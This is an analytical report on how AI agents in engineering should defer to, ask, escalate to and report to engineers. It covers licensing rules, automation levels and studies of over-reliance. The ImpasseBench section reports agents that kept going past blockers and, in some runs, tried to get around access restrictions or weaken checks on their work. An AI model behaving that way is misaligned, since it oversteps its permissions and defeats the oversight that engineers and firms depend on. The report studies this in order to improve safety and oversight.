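NCEES has also issued a position statement on AI, which asks engineers to make independent checks before using AI results. The statement is guidance and is binding only in states that adopt it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) and told them that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

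### How much of the AI's reasoning an engineer must understand

Canadian regulators also hold the engineer fully responsible, but they differ on how well the engineer must understand the AI. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), which Ontario's regulator has adopted as a guideline, advises engineers not to rely on AI outputs where safety or the environment is at risk unless they understand the processes and reasoning behind those outputs. A strict reading of this advice would exclude LLM agents from such work, because nobody can fully trace how an LLM produces its output.

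Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator, PEGNL, accepts in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) that engineers may be unable to verify an LLM's internal logic in the traditional way. It asks them to compensate with closer oversight and an independent review of the output before they rely on it.

PEGNL's approach is more practical and probably loses little safety. An engineer can check that a line of a script converts pounds to newtons correctly without knowing why an LLM wrote it. But to judge whether a design will still work when the load changes, the engineer has to understand the engineering reasons for it, such as why a rib is where it is.

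British Columbia's advisory is more specific about checks. Engineers may need to record the tool's version, run test cases through it and keep the inputs and outputs. If a risk assessment classes the work as high-risk, an independent professional must review it. Firms must keep project records for at least ten years, so an engineer may have to explain an agent's decision long after the firm has stopped using the model that made it.

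### Aviation and the EU AI Act

Aviation regulators divide AI systems by how much they leave to the user. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, has four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Every decision |
| 1 | Helps the user gather information, analyse it or decide | The decision itself |
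| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically | Oversight of those decisions and actions |
| 3 | Runs operations automatically | Little or no intervention in real time |

The step from Level 1 to Level 2 matters most for deferral. At Level 1, nothing happens until the person decides. At Level 2, the system can act first, so the person has to notice a bad decision and intervene. At Level 3, as EASA describes it, the user may be somewhere else or not present at all, so any control has to come mostly before the operation starts, when the user decides what the system may do.

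The GKN agent would fall roughly under Level 2, since it chose and carried out its own steps while an engineer supervised. But the level does not change who signs the stress report. EASA's draft guidance now extends to Level 3, but the agency's first rulemaking proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace. That proposal follows the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

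Article 14 of that Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Apart from a special rule for remote biometric identification, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision.

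The Act covers less engineering work than its name suggests. It treats an AI system as high-risk if, for example, the system is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that needs certification by an outside body. The high-risk category also includes safety components used to manage road traffic or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system that controls a lift's brakes could therefore be high-risk, but an agent that only helps design the brake bracket probably would not be, because it is not part of the finished lift.

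Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, but EU aviation rules must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the rulemaking that will do this.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

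### What a level of automation tells an agent to do

Scales like EASA's go back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who proposed ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything up to carrying out the decision. At level 3 the computer suggests an option that the person may ignore. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces its choice in time for the person to stop it. At level 7 it acts and then reports what it did, and at level 10 it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

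The difference between levels 5 and 6 is easy to overlook. If the engineer is on holiday, a level 5 agent waits for approval, but a level 6 agent treats silence as consent and sends the order for the mould, so a firm that wants an approval gate needs level 5.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver mainly when it is stuck or proposes a consequential action, while an observer watches the agent and can switch it off. The paper treats the level of autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so a firm can keep a very capable agent at a low level.

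A single level rarely suits a whole project. In 2000 Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, proposed setting the level separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A firm can go further and set it for each kind of decision. For the pump cover, the settings on the 1978 scale might be:

| Decision | Level | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Convert units in a load file | 7 | Converts them and reports it |
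| Edit the draft model | 7 | Edits it and logs the change |
| Choose between a lighter and a stiffer cover | 3 | Recommends one; the engineer chooses |
| Release the file to the toolmaker | 5 | Prepares the order and waits for approval |

Once a firm has made such a list, the agent has a clear instruction for each decision on it. The levels do not determine which decisions belong on the list. They also do not cover missing information, so an agent at level 7 that cannot find the load case still has to ask for it. Finally, they set no standard for approval, so an engineer who clicks "approve" after two seconds satisfies level 5 but would fall far short of responsible charge.

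### The argument from responsibility

Licensing rules are a fact about current law, and legislators could change them. The argument for keeping a person in charge even if agents become more accurate than engineers runs roughly as follows:

1. When an engineering decision harms someone, somebody should answer for it.
2. Answering for a decision means giving reasons for it and bearing the consequences, such as paying damages or losing a licence.
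3. An AI agent cannot bear those consequences.
4. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a decision only if that person made it, or understood and controlled it well enough to change it.
5. Therefore a person must make every decision that could harm someone, or control it to that degree.

Current rules are consistent with the third premise. An agent can write out its reasons, but it has no licence or money to lose. According to Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026), engineers in many European countries hold the authority to certify work personally and cannot delegate it to a tool. PEGNL warns that engineers cannot blame software for their results or use it as a defence in disciplinary proceedings.

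But the first three premises do not show that a person has to make each decision. A company can pay damages for a decision that none of its employees made. Engineers are also routinely responsible for automatic devices. A pressure relief valve opens without anyone's approval, and the engineer who chose its size and set its opening pressure is responsible for what it does. That engineer understood and controlled the valve in advance, which satisfies the fourth premise. The conclusion is therefore too strong, because a person can sometimes decide for a whole class of cases.

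This works when the engineer can foresee what the device will do. An engineer could take responsibility in advance for an agent's unit conversions, after testing them. Doing so is much harder for an agent that may redesign a part in ways nobody listed. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that if a machine learns its behaviour, its makers and users may have too little control over it for anyone to fairly hold them responsible. For open-ended design decisions that could hurt people, the argument does succeed, and somebody has to examine the particular design.

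### When a signature only moves the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised the best-known objection to relying on a human supervisor. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, protecting the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand, which they had little practice doing at that altitude. Public discussion focused more on their errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

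An engineer who has twenty minutes to approve an agent's design for a complex part is in a similar position. The engineer's signature is on the drawing, but the engineer could not have found the mistake. By the fourth premise, it is unfair to blame the engineer, and the signature has not made anyone safer.

Defenders of the licensing rules can reply that the engineer is free to refuse, and that the risk of losing a licence is a good reason to check properly. Engineers and Geoscientists BC tells engineers not to use an AI tool if they lack the competence to identify its risks. But this reply holds only if working conditions allow the engineer to check properly and refuse. An engineer who has to approve 40 designs in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, and people who approve many requests tend to start approving them by habit. If the employer also treats every refusal as a delay, the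 engineer has little real freedom to refuse.

Another reply is to share the responsibility more widely. NSPE wants people who design, develop or deploy AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. PEGNL requires firms to set internal policies for using AI, in addition to the duties it gives individual engineers. Article 14 also requires the system's provider to make effective oversight possible. These measures address Elish's complaint more directly because they apply to the people who decide how the agent works and how much time the engineer gets.

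Elish's objection is convincing when the engineer merely signs the design, but it doesn't justify letting the agent decide alone, because then no individual would have examined the design. It supports giving the engineer fewer decisions to approve, involving them earlier in each one, and giving them real power to refuse. A firm can also check whether its engineers understand the designs they sign. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024), explaining its rule on responsible charge, expects an engineer to be able to answer questions about the decisions in the work in enough detail to show proficiency. Before each release, a colleague could ask the engineer a few of these questions, such as why the wall is 3 mm thick and which load case determined that. If the engineer can't answer them, the design isn't ready for the toolmaker.

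## When to ask during the work, and when to stop

An agent with a question worth asking still has to choose when to ask it. If the bracket agent asks about the bolt holes in its first minute, it interrupts the engineer for something it would soon have found on the frame drawing. If it asks for the load case only after the stress analysis, it may have to redo most of the design.

### How an answer loses value

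Gulati and colleagues set an upper bound on what an answer is still worth at time t:

value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t), the commitment, is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. The answer comes too late for those actions. Taken literally, this definition makes an answer worthless if the agent has taken only one action and that action depended on the missing fact. For design work, it makes more sense to measure C as the amount of dependent work already done divided by the total amount of dependent work, including what remains.

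Suppose designing a bracket takes 40 hours: 4 for the concept, 6 for sizing, 10 for a detailed model, 12 for stress analysis and 8 for drawings. Three facts are missing. Whether technicians must be able to repair the bracket affects the work from the concept onwards, the load case affects it from sizing onwards, and the tightening torque of the bolts affects only the stress analysis and drawings. The table gives each answer's maximum remaining value as a share of its value at the start.

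| Missing fact | After concept | After sizing | After detailed model | After stress analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must be repairable? | 90% | 75% | 50% | 20% |
| Load case | 100% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Bolt torque | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The agent can work for 20 hours before an answer about the torque becomes less useful, and by then it may have found the torque in a company standard. But it should ask about repair before it chooses a concept.

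The table counts all finished work as lost, but an agent can redo some of it quickly. If the load changes, the agent may only have to rerun a script. If a one-piece bracket has to become a bolted one, the geometry, mesh and drawings all have to change. The agent should therefore ask about the concept before it asks about numbers, even when both affect a similar amount of work.

Early mistakes can cause a lot of rework for human design teams too. In *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development*, Tan, Otto and Wood (2017) traced 58 missed requirements in two drone programmes to the decisions that caused them. Of the 17 activities before the company fixed the concept, ten (59%) led to at least one missed requirement, compared with 28% of the activities between that point and the design freeze. Mistakes from the concept stage took more than ten times as much rework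 if the team found them late.

In an illustration from NASA's systems engineering guidance, design uses about 15% of a project's life-cycle cost but commits about 75% of it. The exact share is open to dispute. *Design determines 70% of cost* rejects the similar figure in its title and argues that design tools should take more account of what the business does later.

### Supplying the answer at different times

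To measure the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues supplied missing facts to agents that could not ask questions. They used 84 tasks with incomplete instructions: 36 that required software tools, 30 office tasks in a simulated company and 18 code repairs. They measured how many actions an agent needed with full instructions, then supplied the missing fact after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of that number. They did over 6,000 runs, including comparison runs in which agents had full instructions or never got the missing fact.

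The table shows the share of cases where at least one of three attempts succeeded. A case is one task with one model. A goal is what the user wants delivered, an input is the data to use, and a constraint is a rule or limit.

| Missing fact | Cases | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
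| Input, tool tasks | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, code repair | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, code repair | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Constraint, code repair | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On the tool tasks, when the goal was missing, the agent needed to be told it within about the first tenth of the work. Success was 0.78 when the answer came that early and 0.40 when it never came. By 70% of the way through, the answer made no difference. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so a tenth of the work was one or two actions. For an engineering agent, this means settling the goal before design work starts.

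Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents can wait until about halfway through a task to ask for missing inputs, because they can find some of them by exploring. The tool tasks support this only weakly. The difference between 0.36 with an answer at the halfway point and 0.33 without an answer is about one case out of 28, and most of the benefit of an answer was already gone by 30% of the way through.

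On code repair, even late answers helped. A constraint supplied 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68. This may be because agents can often rewrite code late in a task. Some repairs also took only one action, so all five delivery times coincided for those repairs. On the office tasks, the timing of a missing goal made no clear difference, but agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions.

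In these small samples, early answers worked best or about as well as later ones. How quickly an answer loses value seems to depend on how easily the agent can change course, and that also varies between design tasks.

None of the models tested asked early enough to settle a missing goal. In 300 sessions on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, although its instructions warned that information might be missing and told it to ask. These models are about a year old. The timing of goals also had no clear effect on office tasks, so the test does not show how much asking late hurt the models' results.

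### Questions in the plan and checkpoints later

An engineering agent can read the project files before it asks anything, because reading does not commit it to a design. It can then send its questions about the goal and the concept in one message, along with its plan. If the engineer loses 20 minutes of concentration to each interruption and spends 10 minutes on each answer, six questions take 80 minutes in one message, compared with three hours if the agent asks them separately.

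Some questions arise only during the work, for example when the stress analysis shows that the bracket needs a rib where a hose runs. The agent may also have made a wrong assumption without noticing. A checkpoint, where the agent shows its results and assumptions before it continues, gives the engineer a chance to spot these questions and any wrong assumptions.

In the 40-hour example, suppose a half-hour checkpoint reveals a wrong assumption about repair that would otherwise surface only at the end.

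| Checkpoint | Rework it can save | Worthwhile if the chance of a wrong assumption is above |
|---|---|---|
| After concept | 36 hours | 1.4% |
| After detailed model | 20 hours | 2.5% |
| After stress analysis | 8 hours | 6.3% |

The first checkpoint should therefore come before the agent starts developing the concept. Another can come at the approval gate before release to the workshop.

Real checkpoints catch fewer mistakes than this calculation assumes. The company that Tan and colleagues studied held formal reviews of the requirements, the preliminary design and the detailed design, but only 15 of the 58 missed requirements were discovered before the design freeze. Tests revealed another 19, and 24 appeared only in service. A quick simulation before each checkpoint might help the engineer catch more mistakes than a written plan alone.

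A firm also cannot rely on the agent to stop by itself before a harmful step. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask about the other. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

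When the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output. The models were also no more likely to hold back when a task involved changing something than when it required only a report. The firm's software should therefore enforce the checkpoint before an irreversible step, rather than leave it to the agent's judgement.

### Working while a question is open

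The best time to ask also depends on how long the engineer takes to reply. If a reply takes two hours and the agent has three hours of work that does not depend on the load case, it should ask at once and do that work while it waits. If it asks only after finishing that work, it will sit idle for two hours.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves, using a simplified model, that having other work can even make it better for an agent to ask a person for a missing fact before searching the records for it. In each period, the agent can either search or do work that doesn't need the fact. In one example, the records have a 50% chance of containing the fact, one search settles whether they do, and the person is available half the time.

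- With no other work left, the agent should search first and ask only if the search fails. The person has to answer 50% of the time.
- With one period of other work left, the agent should ask at once, because a search would delay that work. If the person is unavailable, the agent searches in the meantime and withdraws the question if it finds the fact. The person has to answer 75% of the time.

When the second agent asks immediately, it takes up more of the person's time than if it had searched first, but the total cost, including that time, is lower. A firm should therefore not judge an agent only by how few questions it asks.

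Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the fact, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After three failures, the fourth has an 8% chance. In Wang and colleagues' example with these odds, the agent should ask after one failed search if interrupting the person is as bad as three periods of delay, and after three failed searches if it is as bad as eight.

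When several agents share one engineer, the order in which the engineer should answer questions depends on all those waiting. An urgent question can sometimes wait if its agent will probably find the answer alone. Wang and colleagues designed a policy for this case that cut average costs by 18–31% in simulations, compared with three standard rules. Their model assumes that people always answer correctly and that agents know the odds of finding each fact, which real agents would have to estimate.

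While an agent waits for an answer, it has to keep to work that the answer cannot affect. *Nexus* (2026) describes software for running agents across several devices. The software lets an agent retrieve records while a question is open, but any action that needs consent has to wait. The research agent in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) saves its work before it asks, so the answer cannot refer to something that does not exist. If nobody is there to answer, it can stop spending money instead of waiting forever.

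### Agents that do not stop

Sometimes the agent has no other work left and cannot remove the obstacle. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built a benchmark called ImpasseBench to test whether coding agents then stop. They took 102 solvable software repairs and introduced twelve kinds of fault, such as making the source code read-only. The faults fall into four groups, which all have equivalents in design work:

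| Type of fault | Example in design work | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | The simulation software's licence server refuses one request | Try again |
| Prevents checking | The solver is down, but the CAD model still works | Finish the model and mark it as unchecked |
| Needs outside help | The agent has no access to the load file | Save its work and ask |
| Nothing to fix | The current drawing no longer has the reported clash | Report this |

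For every problem except temporary faults, the researchers defined when an agent had seen enough evidence to recognise it. With read-only code, for example, the agent had to have an edit refused and also either see that another account owned the files or fail to change their permissions. Eight models made 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

When a fault needed outside help, agents without an escalation tool had enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and about a third of the runs ended only when the agent ran out of budget. Chen and colleagues call this over-persistence.

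Over-persistence can also be unsafe. In 3.9% of these runs, the agent tried to get around access restrictions or weaken the checks on its work. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest share of the eight models, at 18%. Every attempt the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

### A tool for escalation and a monitor

The agents could already end a run and report their work as unverified. Chen and colleagues then added a tool for escalating to a person and instructed the agents to use it for lasting obstacles they could not remove. The share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe attempts fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The tool and the instructions were introduced at the same time, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

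The benefit depended on the model. With the tool, Kimi K2.5 used up its budget 73 percentage points less often. The two GPT-5.6 models never used up theirs even without the tool, but they stopped several steps sooner with it. Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model, escalated in only 19.7% of the runs that needed outside help.

For that model, the researchers added a monitor, a simple program that checks the output of the agent's tools. When the output matches a known pattern of evidence, the monitor reminds the agent to consider what work is still possible and gives it a partly completed request for help. The agent still decides what to do. On 102 new tasks, the agent escalated in 42.5% of runs with lasting obstacles, up from 16.3% without the monitor. A script removed the obstacle after each accepted escalation, and the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on tasks without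 faults hardly changed.

Making escalation easier also led the agent to hand off some problems it could have solved. In ten runs with temporary faults, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent escalated without a repair, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

Those ten runs were 0.6% of the runs with temporary faults, while the tool prevented over 1,100 runs from using up their budgets. On this benchmark the tool was clearly worth having. The trade-off would be worse at a firm whose licence server drops out for a few minutes every day.

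### Setting the stopping condition in advance

ImpasseBench treats three refused connections in a row as a lasting fault because its temporary faults clear after two. An engineering firm can't count on faults clearing so predictably, so it has to set limits from experience. For the bracket's stress analysis, it might tell the agent to retry a licence error for up to an hour, to ask for help if the mesh fails three times with the same error, and to report after 20 simulations even if all is going well. The firm should set these limits before the work starts, since the ImpasseBench agents often carried on after they had enough evidence to stop.

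An agent may also be able to continue but be unlikely to succeed. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for when a model should hand a task to a stronger model, and the same calculation works for an engineer. The agent should hand over if its chance of finishing correctly is below

q − γ/L + R/L

where q is the engineer's chance of getting the task right, γ is the cost of handing over, L is the loss from a wrong result and R is the cost of the agent's remaining work. The cost of work already done does not appear, because the agent cannot recover it.

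For example, take q as 90%, γ as 4 hours and L as 40 hours. If the remaining work costs the equivalent of 4 hours at the start, the threshold falls from 90% to 80% by the end. An agent with an 85% chance of success should hand over at the start but finish the task if it is nearly done.

This simple rule leaves out the possibility that one more step will settle the doubt. Shaikh's full solution includes it and calculates a separate threshold for each step. Both versions need a reliable estimate of the agent's chance of success, but the confidence that agents state during long runs is often a poor guide. A firm that uses such a rule should therefore also keep fixed limits on retries, time and money.

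## How an agent should explain a proposal to an engineer

After an agent stops, the engineer has to work from its handoff report, which covers the issue, the evidence, the work done and the decision needed. The engineer may use the report to choose between options, check a result or take over the work, and each task requires different information.

### What the engineer needs

To choose between options, the engineer needs to know which requirement or objective each one affects, and by how much. The agent should also list the options it rejected and why, because it may have dropped a good one based on a false assumption. The engineer also needs to know how much the result changes if an input changes. A bracket that is still the best choice if the load rises by 20% needs less thought than one that fails if the load rises by 5%.

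To check a result, the engineer needs the inputs, assumptions and method, and a list of what the agent did and did not verify. The engineer can't tell from a stress of 120 MPa alone whether it came from a single coarse mesh or from three meshes that gave similar results.

An engineer taking over the work needs to know which files are current, what is finished and what the agent tried without success. Otherwise they may repeat a failed attempt or build on a half-finished model.

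The report should always state exactly what the agent wants the engineer to decide. If the agent only writes "Please review", the engineer has to work out what is in doubt, whereas a question about one temperature may take a minute to answer.

### A handoff report for a pump

Suppose an agent is choosing a pump that lifts cooling water from an open tank. If the pressure at the pump's inlet falls too low, the water boils there, and the collapsing bubbles damage the pump. Engineers express the margin against boiling as suction head, in metres of water. Every pump needs a minimum suction head, and hotter water reduces the suction head available. The brief lists a normal water temperature of 60 °C and a monthly hot flush, but not the temperature of the flush.

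A poor report might read:

> Pump A meets all hydraulic requirements with a comfortable margin. The analysis covered flow, head and suction conditions and followed good engineering practice. Operating temperatures may vary, so could you review the attached calculations and confirm that you are happy to proceed?

This is accurate at 60 °C. But the engineer can't tell from it that the flush might damage the pump, and it takes less effort to approve the choice than to open the attachments. A better report would be:

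| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | How hot is the water during the monthly flush? Up to 70 °C, pump A is suitable. From 70 to 80 °C, we need pump B, which costs €2,100 more. Above 80 °C, we may need a new layout. |
| Requirement affected | Company pump standard: suction head at least 0.5 m above the pump's minimum |
| Evidence | Available suction head: 5.7 m at 60 °C, 4.6 m at 70 °C, 3.0 m at 80 °C. Minimum: 4.0 m for pump A, 1.8 m for pump B. |
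| Sources searched | Brief, piping drawing, old pump's data sheet. None gives the flush temperature. |
| Assumptions | Pump 1.5 m above the water (drawing), 1.2 m lost in the pipe (calculated with a clean strainer), air pressure at sea level |
| Sensitivity | A dirty strainer that takes another 0.5 m would lower pump A's limit to about 67 °C. |
| Rejected option | Lowering pump A by 1.5 m to suit 80 °C. The floor is only 0.6 m below it. |
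| Checked | Suction head, with the pipe-flow program and by hand; flow and pressure, against the makers' curves |
| Not checked | The makers' figures for minimum suction head; seals above 70 °C |
| State of the work | Pipe sizes finished and saved. Pump data sheet half complete. Motor not started. Nothing ordered. |

An engineer who knows the flush temperature can answer after reading the first row, and one who doubts the 70 °C limit can check it in a minute. At that temperature, air pressure exceeds water's vapor pressure by the equivalent of 7.3 m of water. Subtracting the 1.5 m lift and the 1.2 m pipe loss leaves 4.6 m, just above the 4.5 m that pump A needs with the margin. A colleague who takes over the job would start with the last two rows.

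### What agents leave out

Agents tend to describe the obstacle well and their own work less well, at least in software. In ImpasseBench, the benchmark of blocked software repairs, an agent could file a ticket asking a person for help. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, rate 3,149 of these tickets without telling it which agent wrote each one.

| Part of the ticket | Share that specified it fully |
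|---|---|
| The blocker | 99.7% |
| The help requested | 100.0% |
| The condition for resuming work | 99.6% |
| The agent's progress, including its checks | 64.3% |

The other 35.7% of tickets only partly described what the agent had changed, what it had tested or what was left to do. Terra judged that the recipient could act immediately on 74.1% of the tickets, and incomplete progress accounted for nearly all the rest.

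The form may be partly to blame, because it had fields for the blocker, the evidence, the recovery attempts, the help needed and the condition for resuming, but none for finished work or test results. Chen and colleagues recommend adding prompts for saved changes, unfinished work and the state of the checks.

An agent that frequently asks for help may not write good tickets. Kimi K2.5 filed a ticket in 82.0% of the runs that needed outside help, but only 52.7% of its tickets were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely filed one, but 86.9% of its tickets were sufficient.

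Terra was given only the task and the ticket, so it could judge whether a ticket was complete but not whether it was true. It also gave its own tickets the highest score, 92.1%, which may partly reflect a bias toward its own style. A better test would be to give the tickets to engineers and measure how quickly they could continue the work.

### Earlier attempts to record design reasoning

Designers tried to write down the reasons for their decisions long before AI agents existed. Such a record is called a design rationale. In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the Issue-Based Information System, or IBIS, which records issues, the possible positions on each, and the arguments for and against each position. If the issue is which pump to use, "Pump A" is one position, and "it lacks suction head in hot water" is an argument against it.

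Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC), which Allan MacLean and colleagues published in 1991, makes the comparison more explicit. It records a question, the options and the criteria, and marks whether each option does well or badly on each criterion:

| Which pump? | Suction head at 80 °C | Price | Fits above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A where it is | Bad | Good | Good |
| Pump A, 1.5 m lower | Good | Good | Bad |
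| Pump B | Good | Bad | Good |

If an engineer later reads that the floor will be 2 m lower, they can see at once from this table that the cheaper pump is possible again.

Neither method became routine in engineering. Recording the reasons takes time during the design, while the benefit comes later and often goes to someone else. Jonathan Grudin pointed out in 1988 that software for groups tends to fail when the people who do the extra work don't benefit from it. Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall added in 1999 that people resist sorting half-formed ideas into fixed categories. A record also becomes misleading if nobody updates it when the design changes.

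An agent removes much of the writing work, because it can fill in the table as it works and update it after every change. But somebody still has to read the table, and if the agent fills it in afterwards, it may contain reasons that played no part in the agent's choice. QOC also covers only the choice between options, so a handoff report has to add the checks the agent ran and the state of the files.

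### Whether explanations improve decisions

In experiments, mostly with non-experts, people often decided no better with an explanation of an AI proposal than without one, because an explanation can also make a wrong proposal more convincing. Accepting a wrong AI proposal is called over-reliance.

Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law-school entrance test, with about 100 workers in each version of the experiment. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the workers, so that each could correct the other. Some workers saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a short argument for the answer. On the review tasks, workers earned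 a little for each correct answer and a bonus if they scored above 90%. They could not earn the bonus by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

People working alone judged beer reviews correctly 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, their accuracy rose to 89%, higher than that of people or the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation, it was 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them.

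The averages combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. Since the AI was right on 84% of the beer reviews, a gain of one percentage point on those would cancel out a loss of about five points on the rest. That might be a bad trade for an engineering firm, because a wrong design that passes review usually costs far more than an unnecessary second look at a good one.

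*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people accept wrong answers when checking takes too much effort. In its main experiment, 340 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the other half also saw the path to it highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

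On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest, 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, because following a line is much quicker than solving the maze. The researchers then gave another 170 people the same path in words, such as "left, up, right". They accepted wrong answers more often than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as often as people who got no explanation.

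The maze experiment favoured explanations in one respect. Every wrong answer came with a visible error, while an agent can give a smooth argument for a wrong design with nothing in it that looks like a wall. Even so, the idea that people weigh the effort of checking is useful for engineering, and it leads to a rule much like the one for asking questions. Let s be the engineer's estimate that the proposal is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and v the cost of a check that would reveal the error. Checking is worthwhile if

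v < (1 − s)L

Suppose an engineer's confidence that a proposal is right, s, is 95%, and the time lost if it is wrong, L, is 40 hours. A check is then worth up to 2 hours, so the engineer will skip it if it means spending 3 hours rebuilding the calculation. If the report shows where to look and cuts the check to 20 minutes, the engineer should do it. But if the report is also so persuasive that s rises to 99.5%, a check seems worth only 12 minutes, and the engineer will skip it. An explanation should therefore make checking easier without making the proposal sound more certain than the evidence justifies.

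### Recent studies of explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested explanations and sources separately. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared LLM responses, some right and some wrong. The responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

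Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Adding either an explanation or sources made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. An engineering agent's report should link to the drawing, data sheet or simulation file behind each number, since these serve as its sources.

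People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. This result is tentative, because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so, but it suggests that an agent should not leave out conflicting evidence. If the pipe-flow program gives 4.6 m and the hand calculation gives 3.9 m, the agent should show the engineer both figures.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of an agent that operates a computer, is the nearest test of a report like the one for the pump. People using the usual log of steps and summaries missed small but important errors. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A good layout may therefore save the engineer time without helping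 them catch more mistakes.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether a check has worked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. When they missed a defect, they were often still highly confident, because they had run generic checks or misread the evidence. A handoff report should therefore suggest a specific check that would fail if the proposal were wrong. For pump A, that means checking the suction head at the flush temperature, since running the pump at 60 °C would not reveal a fault.

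Some people barely use the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people often did not consider the explanation in detail, especially when the AI agreed with them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed the explanations and looked at them for longer, but did not accept more or fewer suggestions. The researchers think their explanations were not prominent or concise enough.

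A recommendation can also affect people's judgement without changing their overall performance. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to reach a positive decision, and that the effect was as large for experts as for novices. The pump report reduces this risk by stating which pump suits which temperature, so the engineer supplies the temperature before anyone picks a pump.

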